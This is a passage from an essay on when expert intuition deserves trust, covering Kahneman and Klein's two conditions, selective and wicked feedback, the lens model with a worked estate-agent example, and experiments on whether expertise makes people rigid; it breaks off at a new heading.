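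The way people search their memories probably contributes to this. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest that people rely more on reasons for the answer they have chosen than on reasons against it. A person who leans towards an answer may gradually look more for supporting evidence, or may favour that evidence later when deciding how sure to be. If so, writing down as much of the relevant evidence as possible before choosing should reduce the bias.

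Kahneman and his colleagues have mostly studied a different source of false confidence, in which people answer an easy question in place of a hard one. In one of their problems, people estimate the grade average of Julie, who is about to graduate from university, knowing only that she read fluently at the age of four. Most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as her early reading, because they judge how precocious she was and convert that judgment into a grade.

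This ignores how weakly early reading and university grades are related. Suppose the correlation between them is 0.2 and Julie's reading was two standard deviations above average, putting her in the top 2 or 3 percent of children. The best guess for her grades is then 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 standard deviations above average, which makes her a good student but not a remarkable one. People who answer intuitively show little sign of making this adjustment. The same problem arose in judging Kahneman's officer candidates. A man who took charge impressively in a field test seemed certain to take charge in combat, regardless of how closely the two were actually related.

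People are also unaware of much that influences them. If an interviewer first asks whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, people think of Mercedes and BMWs and give a high estimate of the average price. If the question uses $30,000 instead, they are more likely to think of Volkswagens. Kahneman and Klein expect the two groups' estimates to differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the two figures. People in such experiments confidently deny that the first number affected them. Researchers have also found large effects of this kind outside the laboratory, in courtrooms and property sales.

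Knowing the right method doesn't seem to be enough either. In 1969 Kahneman and his long-time collaborator Amos Tversky asked experts in research methods how many cases they would include in various studies. The experts, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, relied on intuition, broke rules they certainly knew, and made poor choices. Kahneman and Tversky advised researchers to calculate sample sizes instead of guessing them.

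### What a selector never sees

In many jobs, experience fails to correct this because the feedback is selective. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth made this point in 1978 about people who choose job applicants and never learn how the rejected ones would have done. Larrick and Feiler explain that to find out whether a degree from a famous university predicts success, a manager would need to see successes and failures among applicants with and without such a degree.

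Suppose that 100 people apply for 30 jobs, and that 70 of them would succeed if hired. A selector who picks 30 applicants at random can expect about 21 to succeed. If he believes he chose them by judgment, 21 good employees out of 30 looks like a respectable record, and he can probably find a particular reason for each of the nine failures. He never learns that about 49 of the 70 people he turned away, the same 70 percent, would also have succeeded.

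Suppose a highly skilled selector faces the same applicants and 27 of her 30 choices succeed. Then 43 of the 70 she rejected would have succeeded, or 61 percent, against 90 percent of those she hired. The difference between these two rates reflects her skill, but she sees only the rate for those she hired. Chance also affects that rate. About a quarter of selectors who chose at random would see 23 or more of their choices succeed, and they would have good reason to think they were skilled at spotting talent.

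The same thing happens wherever an early decision determines what a person sees later. Doctors often hear back from only some of their patients, who may not be typical. A shop manager with coats left over can count how many too many she ordered, but if she sells out, she knows only that customers wanted more. Larrick and Feiler report that people in this position come to underestimate demand, even when they are trained in managing stock and rewarded for accuracy.

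Selective feedback can't explain every case of misplaced confidence. Some people seem to have gone wrong mainly in how they used the evidence they had. Kahneman stayed confident even after the training school told him how poor the assessments were. Baseball scouts had plenty of chances to learn, yet they gave too much weight to players' appearance, and their teams overvalued speed compared with patience and power in hitting.

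Good feedback does seem to help, though. When American weather forecasters said in the 1970s that there was a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained about 90 percent of the time. Larrick and Feiler attribute this accuracy partly to the forecasters making predictions every day and learning the results within 24 hours, and partly to weather being fairly predictable. So confidence is not always misleading, but the forecasters' confidence deserves trust only because someone has checked it against the weather for years.

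### The naturalistic reply

Researchers who admire expert intuition accept most of these results but dispute what follows from them. They mainly argue that the tasks were mostly noisy. In Goldberg's study, even the best possible weighting of the test scores reached a correlation of only .46 with the diagnosis, so no one could have done very well by weighting those scores. The formulas in the studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed were also often wrong, though less often than the clinicians. On this view, people do worse than formulas when the cues are weak because a formula detects weak cues better and uses them consistently. People may still do well where the cues are strong, as they probably are when a burning building is about to collapse.

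Kahneman and Klein add that nobody has produced a "smoking gun", a study in which clinicians missed a highly valid cue that the formula found and used. They would not expect one, because people usually find simple and valid cues if they get enough experience and rapid feedback. This is a fair point against anyone who cites Meehl to show that experts are incompetent. But a patient who relies on a clinician's prognosis still gets the less accurate forecast, whatever the reason.

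The choice of standard also matters, since a psychologist who predicts less accurately than the formula may still be among the best in her field. But the peer standard that Klein and his colleagues use has a serious weakness, because a whole profession can be wrong. For centuries doctors agreed that bloodletting worked. The most respected of them could have been excellent by their colleagues' standards while harming their patients, and only a comparison with outcomes could have revealed the harm.

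Some of the studies may also have made experts work in an unnatural way. Goldberg's psychologists saw 11 numbers but not the patient. In a study of skin diseases that Larrick and Feiler describe, trainee doctors diagnosed more accurately when they read a list of the visible signs before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, apparently because it disrupted their usual way of looking. So a test that gives experts ready-made cues may keep them from using part of their skill. But this doesn't explain why the clinicians in Meehl's review lost to the formula, since they generally had more information than it did.

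The reply explains why the clinicians lost, but it does much less to explain why they were so sure of themselves. If a task is mostly noise, an expert who understood it would be unsure about most cases. If the training school's figures were right, Kahneman's candidates were at least as hard to predict as Goldberg's patients, yet he felt he could tell how each of them would do.

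## The conditions both sides accepted

Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to explain why the fire captain's sense of danger deserved trust and the young Kahneman's certainty about his officer candidates did not. They had expected to disagree on many points but agreed on most of them, and they gave their 2009 article the subtitle "A Failure to Disagree". Their remaining differences were mainly matters of taste. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident pseudo-experts get their comeuppance, and Klein recoiled at the word "bias".

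Kahneman and Klein base their argument on Simon's idea that skilled intuition is recognition. From this they derive two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain valid cues that distinguish one situation from another, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn what those cues indicate. The expert need not be able to name the cues. If either condition is not met, an intuition can be right only by luck.

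The first condition is that the expert's environment gives reliable signs of what will happen. A burning building very probably shows some sign before it collapses. A share probably shows none before it rises, because if public information reliably showed which shares would rise, investors would already have bought them and pushed up the price. Kahneman and Klein would therefore trust an experienced fire commander about a building sooner than an experienced trader about a share, however clever the trader. They consider medicine and firefighting environments of fairly high validity, and treat the future prices of individual shares and long-range political events as practically unpredictable.

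The second condition requires long practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". The amount of practice needed depends on the skill. A common estimate for chess masters is 10,000 hours, but Larrick and Feiler point out that researchers get such figures by adding up the hours of people who reached the top. The figure therefore describes gifted people who had reason to keep going, and some players have become grandmasters after only 3,000 hours. The practice also has to stay difficult, because someone who plays tennis against beginners for 10,000 hours will stop improving long before the end.

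Practice without valid cues can produce confidence and even a good record. If 1,000 traders each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about 31 would beat it five years in a row by luck alone. Kahneman and Klein call the financial industry a rich source of people who mistake this kind of luck for skill.

### Valid environments can be uncertain

A valid cue only has to improve the odds, as it does in poker, which Kahneman and Klein group with warfare. Suppose a poker player has learned to find even-money bets that she wins 55 percent of the time. After 100 such bets, she still has nearly one chance in five of not being ahead. After 1,000, her chance of being ahead is more than 99.9 percent. An evening's results therefore couldn't confirm her skill, even if she had it from the first hand. Uncertainty also slows learning, because good bets often lose and bad ones often win, so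 people need more practice to find weaker cues.

Kahneman and Klein use the word "validity" a little loosely. Their definition requires *stable* relations between cues and events, but when they call an environment low in validity, they usually mean that the relations are *weak*. The signs that a borrower will default may be weak yet stay the same for decades, which makes them well suited to a formula. The badge on the shopper's kettle was a strong but unstable sign, because it stopped indicating quality when the company sold the name. Intuition needs relations that are strong enough for a person to pick up and stable enough to still hold when she uses them.

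Human judgment is also not favoured when the environment is almost perfectly predictable. Kahneman and Klein expect an automatic system, such as the automatic transport in airports, to do better there simply because people's attention lapses. On their view, then, human intuition competes best when the cues are strong enough that people don't miss them but the task is not so regular that a machine makes no errors.

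### Which occupations qualify

Seventeen years earlier, Shanteau had argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that two groups of researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different ones. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and concluded that they performed poorly, while cognitive psychologists had mostly studied experts in static subjects, such as physics, and admired them. The table gives the results of Shanteau's review of the evidence by occupation, as Kahneman and Klein report them.

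| Performance of experienced people | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

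Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated the good performers from the poor ones. He found the features that Kahneman and Klein later settled on, namely predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback. He also found that experts do better when the thing they judge is stable, like a soil sample, than when it can change from day to day, like a psychiatric patient. Stability seems to help but not to be essential, because fires change quickly and Kahneman and Klein are still willing to trust fire commanders.

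The lists illustrate the conditions better than they test them. Shanteau knew which occupations had done well before he looked for what they had in common, and he was likely to find some pattern among about twenty occupations and a handful of possible features. To test the conditions properly, researchers would use the feedback and cues in an unstudied occupation to predict how well its experts perform, and then measure their performance.

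### Skill in part of a job

Kahneman and Klein are most interested in the occupations in the last row of the table, where professionals have real skill in some of their tasks and none in others. They call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the norm. An auditor, for example, may be very good with "hard" figures such as the money customers owe but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

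Accuracy in weather forecasting can differ widely between tasks, so a forecaster's good record on temperature doesn't establish that they can predict hail well. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, collected 49 tasks in which researchers had compared people's judgments with a known outcome or other standard. Forecasts of the next day's temperature correlated 0.96 with the actual temperature, compared with 0.71 to 0.74 for rain and other precipitation and 0.43 for hail. The hail forecasts came from a separate study with different forecasters, who worked from radar scans, so the tasks may not account for the whole difference.

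The same review includes nine specialists who estimated the probability of serious heart disease. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with the results of an X-ray examination of the arteries. In another study in the review, three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from biopsy slides, and their ratings had no relation to how long the patients lived. The pathologists may still have read the slides well, because reading a slide and predicting survival are separate tasks, and feedback on the first does little to improve the second.

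Averages for whole fields can therefore mislead. In the figures that Kaufmann and colleagues corrected only for sample size, the correlation was lowest in psychology (0.22), higher in education (0.39) and medicine (0.40), and highest in business (0.50). But two groups of students, who forecast sales and company stock with correlations of 0.98 and 0.84, raised the business average a lot. A group of 38 professional security analysts, who predicted the returns on investments, had a correlation of only 0.12. These figures support Shanteau and Dalgleish's argument in *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010) that researchers should assess experts on the specific tasks they perform.

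Kahneman and Klein had different examples of fractionated expertise in mind. Klein thinks of people who do one task, such as putting out fires, and sometimes meet a situation they have never seen. Kahneman thinks of people who use the knowledge behind one task to do another. For example, a financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially. Judging whether its shares are underpriced is a different task, because the price may already reflect that success. But the analyst uses the same facts for both judgments and probably feels equally well informed.

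Finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, and some of it justifies confidence. They carry that confidence over to their long-term judgments, where it goes largely unchallenged because feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. By contrast, weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually refuse to give opinions outside their own area. Kahneman and Klein think these professionals know their limits because their work has standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. If so, people learn both a skill and its limits from good feedback.

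### Experience that teaches the wrong lesson

An environment can also give feedback that is rapid, frequent and wrong. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments "wicked" when their feedback is missing or misleading, so that experience teaches wrong intuitions. In one of his examples, taken from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas, an early twentieth-century doctor often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues. Many of them did fall ill, because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them the disease.

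This doctor seems to meet both conditions. He had long practice, the outcome followed reasonably soon, and a patient either developed typhoid or did not. A researcher who compared his predictions with the outcomes would have found a high correlation and might have praised his skill. Such a correlation is evidence of skill only if the judgment does not cause the outcome. The doctor could have tested this by writing down his predictions and leaving some of the patients alone.

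Milder cases are probably common. A manager who expects a new recruit to fail may give her dull work and little help, and then see her leave within the year. Each such departure strengthens his belief that he can spot unsuitable people on their first morning. The selectors who never see how rejected applicants would have done are also in a wicked environment, though their problem is missing feedback.

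Kahneman and Klein therefore make wicked environments an exception to their claim that experienced people usually find simple and valid cues. The doctor could not easily have known that he was in a wicked environment.

### The lens model

To say what happens to a skilled judge when the environment changes, it helps to separate the judge from the environment. The lens model does this. The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a person as seeing an outcome through a set of cues, rather as one sees an object through a lens. Both the outcome and the judgment then depend on the same cues:

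outcome = βe,1X₁ + βe,2X₂ + … + εe

judgment = βs,1X₁ + βs,2X₂ + … + εs

The X's are the cues. The βe's are the weights that best predict the outcome, and the βs's are the weights that best reproduce the person's judgments. The two ε's are whatever the weighted sums leave out. The lens model equation, which Goldberg used to compare psychologists with models of themselves, links the two sides:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

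As before, r is the judge's accuracy, Re is the predictability of the environment, Rs is the judge's consistency, and G is the match between the two weighted sums. C is the correlation between the two leftovers, εe and εs. It rises above zero if the judge uses real information that the weighted sums miss, such as an extra cue.

If C is zero, accuracy is G times Re times Rs, so high values for two of them cannot make up for a low value for the third.

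Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered these statistics from 78 papers covering 259 sets of conditions and almost 320,000 judgments.

| Term | Average |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (r) | 0.55 |
| Match (G) | 0.81 |
| Predictability (Re) | 0.79 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.80 |
| Leftover knowledge (C) | 0.05 |

The averages come from their working paper. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different collection of 249 sets of conditions from 86 papers, so its averages may differ a little.

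A correlation of 0.55 is respectable. If judgments and outcomes both follow a bell curve, someone this accurate will put two cases in the right order about 69 percent of the time. Some of this accuracy comes from studies in which people could learn the task from feedback. In studies without that opportunity, the average correlation was 0.44. Kaufmann and colleagues left out the learning studies because they thought managers and doctors seldom get such feedback at work. They found an average of 0.39, or 0.45 after correcting for measurement error.

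These data are a fairly hard test of the two conditions, and the results are mixed. If skill develops only where cues are good, people in more predictable environments should match the environment better and be more consistent. Across all the studies, predictability had almost no relation to match (−0.01) or to consistency (0.08). People in noisy tasks were less accurate, but relative to what the task allowed, they did about as well as people in predictable tasks. In the field studies, which resemble professional work more closely, predictability went with greater consistency (0.52). Its relation to match was weaker (0.22), and with only 45 sets of conditions it could easily be due to chance. These results give the first condition some support, but much less than Kahneman and Klein's confidence in it would suggest.

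The results on feedback fit these conditions less well. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcomes of their judgments improved their performance. Telling them about the task itself, such as how strongly each cue was related to the outcome, did help. They cite earlier experiments in which outcome feedback helped people learn simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but did not help with complex and uncertain ones, where it may even have hindered learning.

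A defender of the second condition can answer that people in the learning studies saw only about 100 cases on average, far fewer than a nurse or a fire commander sees in a career. A single outcome in a noisy task is also hardly unequivocal feedback, since a good judgment often turns out badly. This answer seems reasonable, but it means that getting feedback on every case is a poor reason to trust someone's intuition, because the feedback also has to be clear enough to show which cues deserved attention.

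### A change that leaves the judge as she was

The lens model equation also shows how a change in the environment can ruin a good judge's accuracy. The following example uses invented numbers.

An experienced estate agent predicts how quickly houses will sell from two cues, closeness to the city centre and size of garden, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose the cues are uncorrelated. The best weights for predicting a quick sale are 0.7 for closeness and 0.4 for the garden, so Re is √(0.7² + 0.4²), or 0.806. The agent has learned to weight the cues in this ratio, so G is 1. She is fairly consistent, with an Rs of 0.9, and her lapses are random, so C is 0. Her accuracy is 1 × 0.806 × 0.9, or 0.73.

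If many people begin to work from home and buyers stop caring about the centre, all the predictive power shifts to the garden, and the best weights become 0 and 0.806. The agent still judges houses as before. When cues are uncorrelated, G is the sum of the products of the two sets of weights, divided by the product of the square roots of their sums of squares. Here G is (0.7 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.806) / (0.806 × 0.806), or 0.50, and her accuracy falls to 0.36.

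Or suppose that buyers start to dislike the centre, and being close to it now slows a sale as much as it used to speed one up. The best weights are −0.7 and 0.4, and G becomes (−0.49 + 0.16) / 0.65, or −0.51. Her accuracy is now −0.37. The houses she expects to sell fastest tend to sell slowly, so her clients would do better to reverse her advice.

For comparison, the table adds a case in which both cues lose half their strength. The last column shows how often she would rank two houses correctly, again assuming bell curves.

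| Situation | Re | Rs | G | Accuracy | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she learned it | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 76% |
| The garden takes over | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 62% |
| Closeness reverses | 0.81 | 0.90 | −0.51 | −0.37 | 38% |
| Both cues lose half their strength | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 62% |

The first three rows differ only in how well the agent matches the environment. The environment is equally predictable in all three, and the agent is equally consistent. A newcomer who learned the trade after the change and was just as consistent could reach an accuracy of 0.73, while the veteran's accuracy was 0.36 or −0.37.

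The second and fourth rows have the same accuracy for different reasons. If the garden has become the stronger cue, the agent can recover all the accuracy she lost by learning the new weights. If both cues have weakened, she already uses them as well as anyone could and should become less confident. She could not tell from her results alone which had happened. She would have to check each cue separately to see whether it still went with quick sales.

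Consistency normally improves accuracy, but it reduces accuracy when G is negative. Goldberg found that a model of a judge is usually more accurate than the judge because it applies the judge's weights the same way every time. In this example, such a model would raise the agent's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.81 before the change. After the reversal, it would lower accuracy from −0.37 to −0.41 because it would apply the outdated weights more consistently than the agent does. This may matter for real experts too, since Karelaia and Hogarth found, after allowing for differences between tasks, that experts were more consistent than novices but did not match the environment any better.

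Kahneman and Klein's conditions for using a formula include a low likelihood that it will become obsolete as circumstances change. They also want people to supervise the formula and watch for relevant changes in the environment, although they note that human operators tend to become passive when an algorithm is in charge. They set no such separate condition for human intuition. The word "stable" in their definition of validity may be meant to cover this risk, but a relation that was stable for the twenty years in which someone learned it can still end later.

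### Learning in one setting and judging in another

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) make the missing condition explicit by separating the setting in which a person acquires information from the setting in which the person uses it to predict or choose. A learning environment is "kind" if the information in the two settings matches closely, and "wicked" if it doesn't. This usefully extends Hogarth's earlier idea, which attributed wickedness to faulty feedback alone. An environment can now count as wicked even when the feedback is perfect, because the feedback may come from a setting unlike the one in which the person will need it.

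The definition also covers the older examples. A selector learns from the applicants he hired and uses the lesson to judge everyone who applies. The typhoid doctor learned about patients whose tongues he had touched, and what he learned would not have held for patients he left alone. The estate agent had excellent feedback for years, but her environment became wicked, in this sense, when buyers changed their minds.

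Someone who knows about a mismatch can sometimes allow for it, so Hogarth and colleagues go slightly too far in calling a kind environment a necessary condition for accurate inferences. A nurse who moves from adults to newborns can learn from a colleague which signs of infection are reversed in newborns. But she has to know roughly what the mismatch is, and Hogarth and colleagues themselves suggest using their framework to find where a correction is needed.

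The fire in the skyscraper with damaged heat shielding shows how easily a mismatch can go unnoticed. With heat shielding, a building's supports weaken more slowly in a fire. A commander's sense of how long such a building will stand depends on the shielding working, whether he learned it at fires or in training. When the shielding is damaged, the smoke and flames can look much the same even though the building will stand for far less time. If the shielding was sound at every earlier fire, he had no chance to learn from them how much it mattered.

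Kahneman and Klein use this as an example of people who lacked the opportunity to learn the rules of their environment. That is correct, but anyone applying the conditions on the day would have concluded that an experienced commander's intuition about the building deserved trust. Firefighting has fairly high validity, and such a commander has had years of practice with prompt feedback. He fails the second condition only if "the environment" means fires in skyscrapers with damaged shielding, and nobody could define it that narrowly without knowing about the damage.

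So the two conditions are tests of how a person learned a skill. To rely on that skill today, we also need reason to think that the present situation matches the one in which the person learned it. Neither a long career nor a good record is enough to show that.

### Judging validity in advance

Kahneman and Klein advise people to judge an intuition by the environment and the expert's history of learning it, and to ignore the expert's confidence. This advice is useful only if people can assess an environment before they know how the predictions turn out, which Kahneman and Klein admit is not always easy. For example, when Tetlock began his study of political forecasts, nobody could be sure what he would find.

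Kahneman and Klein risk circular reasoning when they infer from the specialists' failure that long-range politics is unpredictable, and then use that unpredictability to explain the failure. If we judge an environment's validity only by how well its experts do, the first condition just redescribes their results.

Sometimes we can judge whether useful cues exist without relying on experts' records. We can infer from how markets work that public cues about share prices can't be worth much for long. Similarly, anyone who knows how fire damages a building has grounds to expect warning signs before a collapse. Kahneman and Klein reason this way when they say that a detailed study of nurses or firefighters is more likely to turn up useful cues than a study of traders.

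A researcher can also fit a formula to past cases and see how well the cues predicted the outcomes, which is what Re measures. But a low Re shows only that the *recorded* cues were weak. Some of the signs that neonatal nurses used had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, so a formula built from the accepted signs would have made the infections look less predictable than they were. In the lens model studies, C averaged 0.13 when judges had to find the cues themselves and 0.03 when they read them off a sheet. Karelaia and Hogarth take this to mean that the judges were using information that the researchers had left out.

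The most direct way to test an expert's intuition is to record the expert's predictions and score them, which makes arguing about validity largely unnecessary. This works well for predictions about rain and infections, where the outcomes are known within days. It is of little use for forecasting the state of a country in ten years, or for events that happen once in a career.

Fitted formulas and scored predictions also share a limitation that matters more here. They measure the environment as it was when someone collected the data. A perfect set of records from the estate agent's first twenty years would have shown an accuracy of 0.73, but not that buyers were about to change their minds. An expert who has only learned that a cue works has no particular reason to ask whether the environment has changed. Knowing *why* it works gives better protection. A shopper who knows that her kettles last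 because of the factory that makes them can ask whether the factory is still the same, and a commander who knows that the building is standing because of its shielding can ask what has happened to the shielding.

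## Whether expertise makes people rigid

The estate agent calculation assumed that she would keep her old weights after the market turned. A real veteran might adjust, or twenty years of habit might make her slower to adjust than a beginner. Psychologists have argued for both possibilities, but Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) found the evidence on both sides sparse and unconvincing when they reviewed it in *Inflexibility of experts*.

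The psychologist Robert Sternberg wrote in 1996 that expertise has drawbacks as well as benefits, and that one drawback is rigidity. Part of the argument comes from work on creativity. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, observed that the people who made fundamental advances were almost always very young or very new to their field. They may have been less attached to the old ideas, but newcomers also differ from established scientists in other ways, such as how much they stand to lose if the old theory is rejected.

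The rest of the argument comes from research on how skills become automatic. Someone learning to type hunts for each letter, but a year later her fingers go to the keys without any search. The psychologist Gordon Logan explains this as a race. A beginner works out each answer by a general method and stores the solved case in memory. When a similar problem comes up, the general method and memory retrieval start together, and the first to produce an answer wins. With enough stored cases, memory nearly always wins. This saves time and effort, but it cuts off the slower method, which might have revealed that the new problem is different.

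Erik Dane, who studies organisations, calls the resulting condition "cognitive entrenchment". *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010) defines it as a high level of stability in a person's schemas, the organised knowledge they have of their field. Dane proposes that entrenchment depends on the person's task environment and focus of attention as well as on their expertise, so an expert can escape the usual loss of flexibility. This is a theoretical proposal, and most of the experiments on expert rigidity bear on it only indirectly.

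Anders Ericsson, who studied how top performers practise, and Fernand Gobet, who studies chess players, are more optimistic. They think practice teaches a person more methods and finer distinctions. Two chess positions may look the same to a weak player, while a master sees at once that a bishop stands one square further back and that the usual attack will therefore fail. If a master has stored 50,000 or more such patterns, each linked to its own moves, he should be less likely to respond in a stereotyped way than a beginner who knows only a few tricks.

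These two views conflict less than they seem to, because experts refine some distinctions and lose others. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, cites research in which doctors diagnosed cases more accurately than trainees but remembered less of the exact information they had read. Expert radiologists remember the abnormal features of X-rays better than novices do but are noticeably worse at recognising normal X-rays they have seen before. Experts apparently keep the details that have mattered in the past and discard the rest, which works well until a change makes a discarded detail important.

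### Routine and adaptive experts

Some experts may also be more flexible than others. In 1986 the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who are fast and accurate on familiar problems, from adaptive experts, who also understand why their procedures work and can therefore change them or invent new ones. The idea has become popular in education. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) includes experts' "varying levels of flexibility" in new situations among its main findings about expertise.

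Next Level Lab's *Adaptive expertise* (2021), a brief from a research group at Harvard, describes adaptive expertise partly as letting go of outdated information and reusing knowledge in new contexts. Its example is Malik, a metal caster who makes machine parts to tight measurements. He loses his job when new manufacturing methods reduce the demand for casting, then gets an offer from another company. Some of what he knows, such as how different metals respond to heat, will be true wherever he works. But the fine details of making consistent casts may be of little use to an employer that makes its parts another way. To adapt, he has to work out which knowledge still applies, which his daily work at the foundry never required.

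The distinction between routine and adaptive experts is useful only if we can draw it before conditions change. If we call Malik adaptive if he does well in the new job and routine if he does badly, the label doesn't explain his performance. It would be better to ask him beforehand why he uses a particular alloy and what he would do if he couldn't get it. An expert who can answer such questions should cope better later, but researchers would need to follow the same people through a change to test this.

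### When someone changes the rules

The most direct way to test for rigidity is to change a task that people are good at. Peter Frensch and Sternberg did this in 1989 with bridge, a card game in which partners bid for the number of tricks they expect to win and then play the hand. Experts and novices played against a computer under new rules. Some of the changes were perceptual, affecting how the game looked. Others were deep changes to its structure, such as one that Wiley describes to the bidding procedure.

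The deep changes hurt the experts' play more than the novices', while the perceptual changes hurt the novices more. This would make sense if beginners rely on what the cards look like and experts on how the game works. The study is good evidence that a change can hurt experts' play more than novices', but Bilalić and colleagues add that the experts still played the modified game better.

A study of accountants by Marchant, Robinson, Anderson and Schadewald (1991) comes closer to working life. Participants read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. According to Wiley, the expert accountants were then less likely than the novices to apply the new information correctly. Although they had just read about the change, the experts seem to have thought of the old deduction anyway, as one would expect if recognising a familiar expense brings its usual treatment to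 mind.

This is stronger evidence of rigidity than the bridge study, because here the experts actually did worse than people who knew less.

There are reasons for caution, though. An accountant at work can look the rule up again before signing a return. Experienced accountants may also have thought of grounds that would not occur to a novice for allowing a deduction.

A third study that writers on rigidity often cite gives little support to the pessimistic view, because its result has not held up. In the water-level task, people see a tilted container and judge the angle of the water's surface, which stays horizontal. Hecht and Proffitt (1995) found that waitresses and bartenders did this less accurately than people with less experience of serving drinks. They suggested that servers picture a drink in a way that helps them carry it without spilling, and could not stop doing so during the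 task. But Bilalić and colleagues report that when Vasta and others repeated the study in 1997 with better controls, people with more experience of handling liquids did better.

Wiley's experiments used a word puzzle in which people look for a word that connects several others. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than others on puzzles that suggested a wrong answer from baseball, and the more they knew, the more they got stuck. A fan who sees the word "plate" may find it hard to stop thinking of home plate. This shows that knowledge can get in the way, but Wiley chose these puzzles to mislead people who know baseball, and solving them is not part of knowing about baseball.

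### Schedulers with a simplified board

A small Carnegie Mellon University study, *PERFORMANCE =/= BEHAVIOR* (Huguenard, Prietula and Lerch, 1989), recorded what experts do when a task changes. The researchers asked three professional factory schedulers and six undergraduates to rearrange a production schedule by moving magnetic cards on a board. Each card stood for a job on one of three machines, and rules limited which jobs could run where. The task came from the schedulers' own workplace, but the experiment ruled out some of the moves they used there.

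In the first problem, one machine had to shut down unexpectedly for eight hours. The schedulers' standard answer was to finish the interrupted job straight after the shutdown and push the later jobs back. The experiment allowed this, and all three schedulers did it immediately. They took about one minute on average, compared with 3.6 minutes for the students.

The second problem was harder, because postponing a job caused conflicts between the machines. All three schedulers again began with the same sensible strategy, while the students typically tried a move or two, went back and tried something else. The schedulers had difficulty later, when they had to clear up the remaining conflicts and repeatedly proposed moves that were valid at the factory but not in the experiment. The schedulers took 15.5 minutes on average and the students 17.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

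The old habits interfered most with the scheduler who had 20 years' experience. On a later, easier problem, his two colleagues made a standard swap and finished in 2.4 and 3.7 minutes. He tried a similar swap but left out part of it, and took about 12 minutes to reach a less efficient schedule.

Huguenard and colleagues compared three schedulers with six students, too few people to support their conclusion that small changes can bring experts down to the level of novices. The lack of significant differences doesn't show that the groups were equal, and on the second problem two of the three schedulers produced a workable schedule, compared with two of the six students. The researchers also didn't test both groups on the unaltered job, so we don't know how large the experts' advantage was originally. The recordings, which are more informative than the scores, suggest that the experts kept part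 of their expertise. Their opening strategies remained sound, but particular moves from the factory kept interfering.

### Losing more and doing worse

People who say that experts are rigid may mean that a change lowers experts' performance more than novices', or that it leaves experts performing worse than novices. The first can be true without the second. Suppose a veteran gets 90 cases in 100 right before a change and 70 after it, while a newcomer goes from 50 to 48. The veteran now gets 20 fewer cases right and the newcomer only 2 fewer, but the veteran is still far more accurate.

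An expert's performance can fall further than a novice's when the rules change, even if the expert is not rigid, because more of the expert's knowledge depends on the old rules. Someone who was guessing before the change loses nothing. To show that old habits are holding an expert back, researchers need further evidence, such as the expert doing worse than novices who have the same information about the new rules, continuing to give the old response, or learning the new one more slowly.

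The bridge experts lost more than the novices after the deep changes but remained ahead of them. The accountants fell behind the novices, at least in applying the new tax rule. The schedulers kept giving old responses without clearly falling behind. These studies make it likely that old habits interfere with experts' work after a change, but they give much less reason to think that novices usually overtake experts.

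Which measure matters depends on the decision. A client choosing between an old accountant and a young one after a tax reform should ask who will now do the return better. If the old accountant's employer is deciding whether to pay for retraining, the employer should ask how much worse he has become at the work. Neither can learn much from a short experiment about how the two accountants will compare in a year. The schedulers had only about two hours in all, and people who make forbidden moves for an afternoon may stop making them by the end of the week.

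### The water jugs

The set effect can make people look rigid even when nothing has changed. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. In a puzzle of this kind, the solver might have jugs that hold 14, 36 and 8 litres and need to measure exactly 6 litres. One method is to fill the 36-litre jug, then pour off enough to fill the 14-litre jug once and the 8-litre jug twice, which leaves 6 litres. A much shorter method is to fill the 14-litre jug and pour off 8 litres.

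Luchins gave people five jug puzzles that they could solve by the same long method. The next two puzzles allowed either the long method or a short one, and over 80 percent of people failed to notice the short one. The last puzzle required the short method. For instance, with jugs of 15, 40 and 4 litres and a target of 11, the long method leaves 17 litres, but filling the 15-litre jug and pouring off 4 leaves 11. On this last puzzle, 64 percent of people failed, compared with 5 percent of those who had not done the first five puzzles.

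The difference between 64 and 5 percent is a very large effect for five short puzzles. But the participants were not experts. They had learned one method minutes earlier and had no wider knowledge to fall back on, whereas experts know many methods and have seen each of them fail.

### The familiar mate

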